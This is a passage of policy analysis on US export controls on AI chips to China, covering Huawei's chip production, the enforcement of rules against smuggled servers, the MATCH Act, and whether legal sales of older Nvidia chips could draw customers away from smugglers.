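This is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but it doesn't show how quickly China would have reached that goal without the controls. Many Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to help Huawei improve its own. We don't know how large this effect is, because nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made otherwise.

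In the short run, Huawei's main problem is production, since it already couldn't meet demand for its chips in 2026. If BIS had stopped every smuggled server that year, Huawei would have had a longer waiting list but few extra chips to sell. The MATCH Act targets production, though it would also give Chinese makers of chipmaking machines a more secure home market.

Washington could combine strict enforcement with legal sales of older chips. The return of the H20 in 2025 suggested that legal sales can take customers from smugglers, and perhaps from Huawei too. But Chinese companies would have more compute than under a ban that worked, and Beijing could still prevent the plan from working by refusing the chips.
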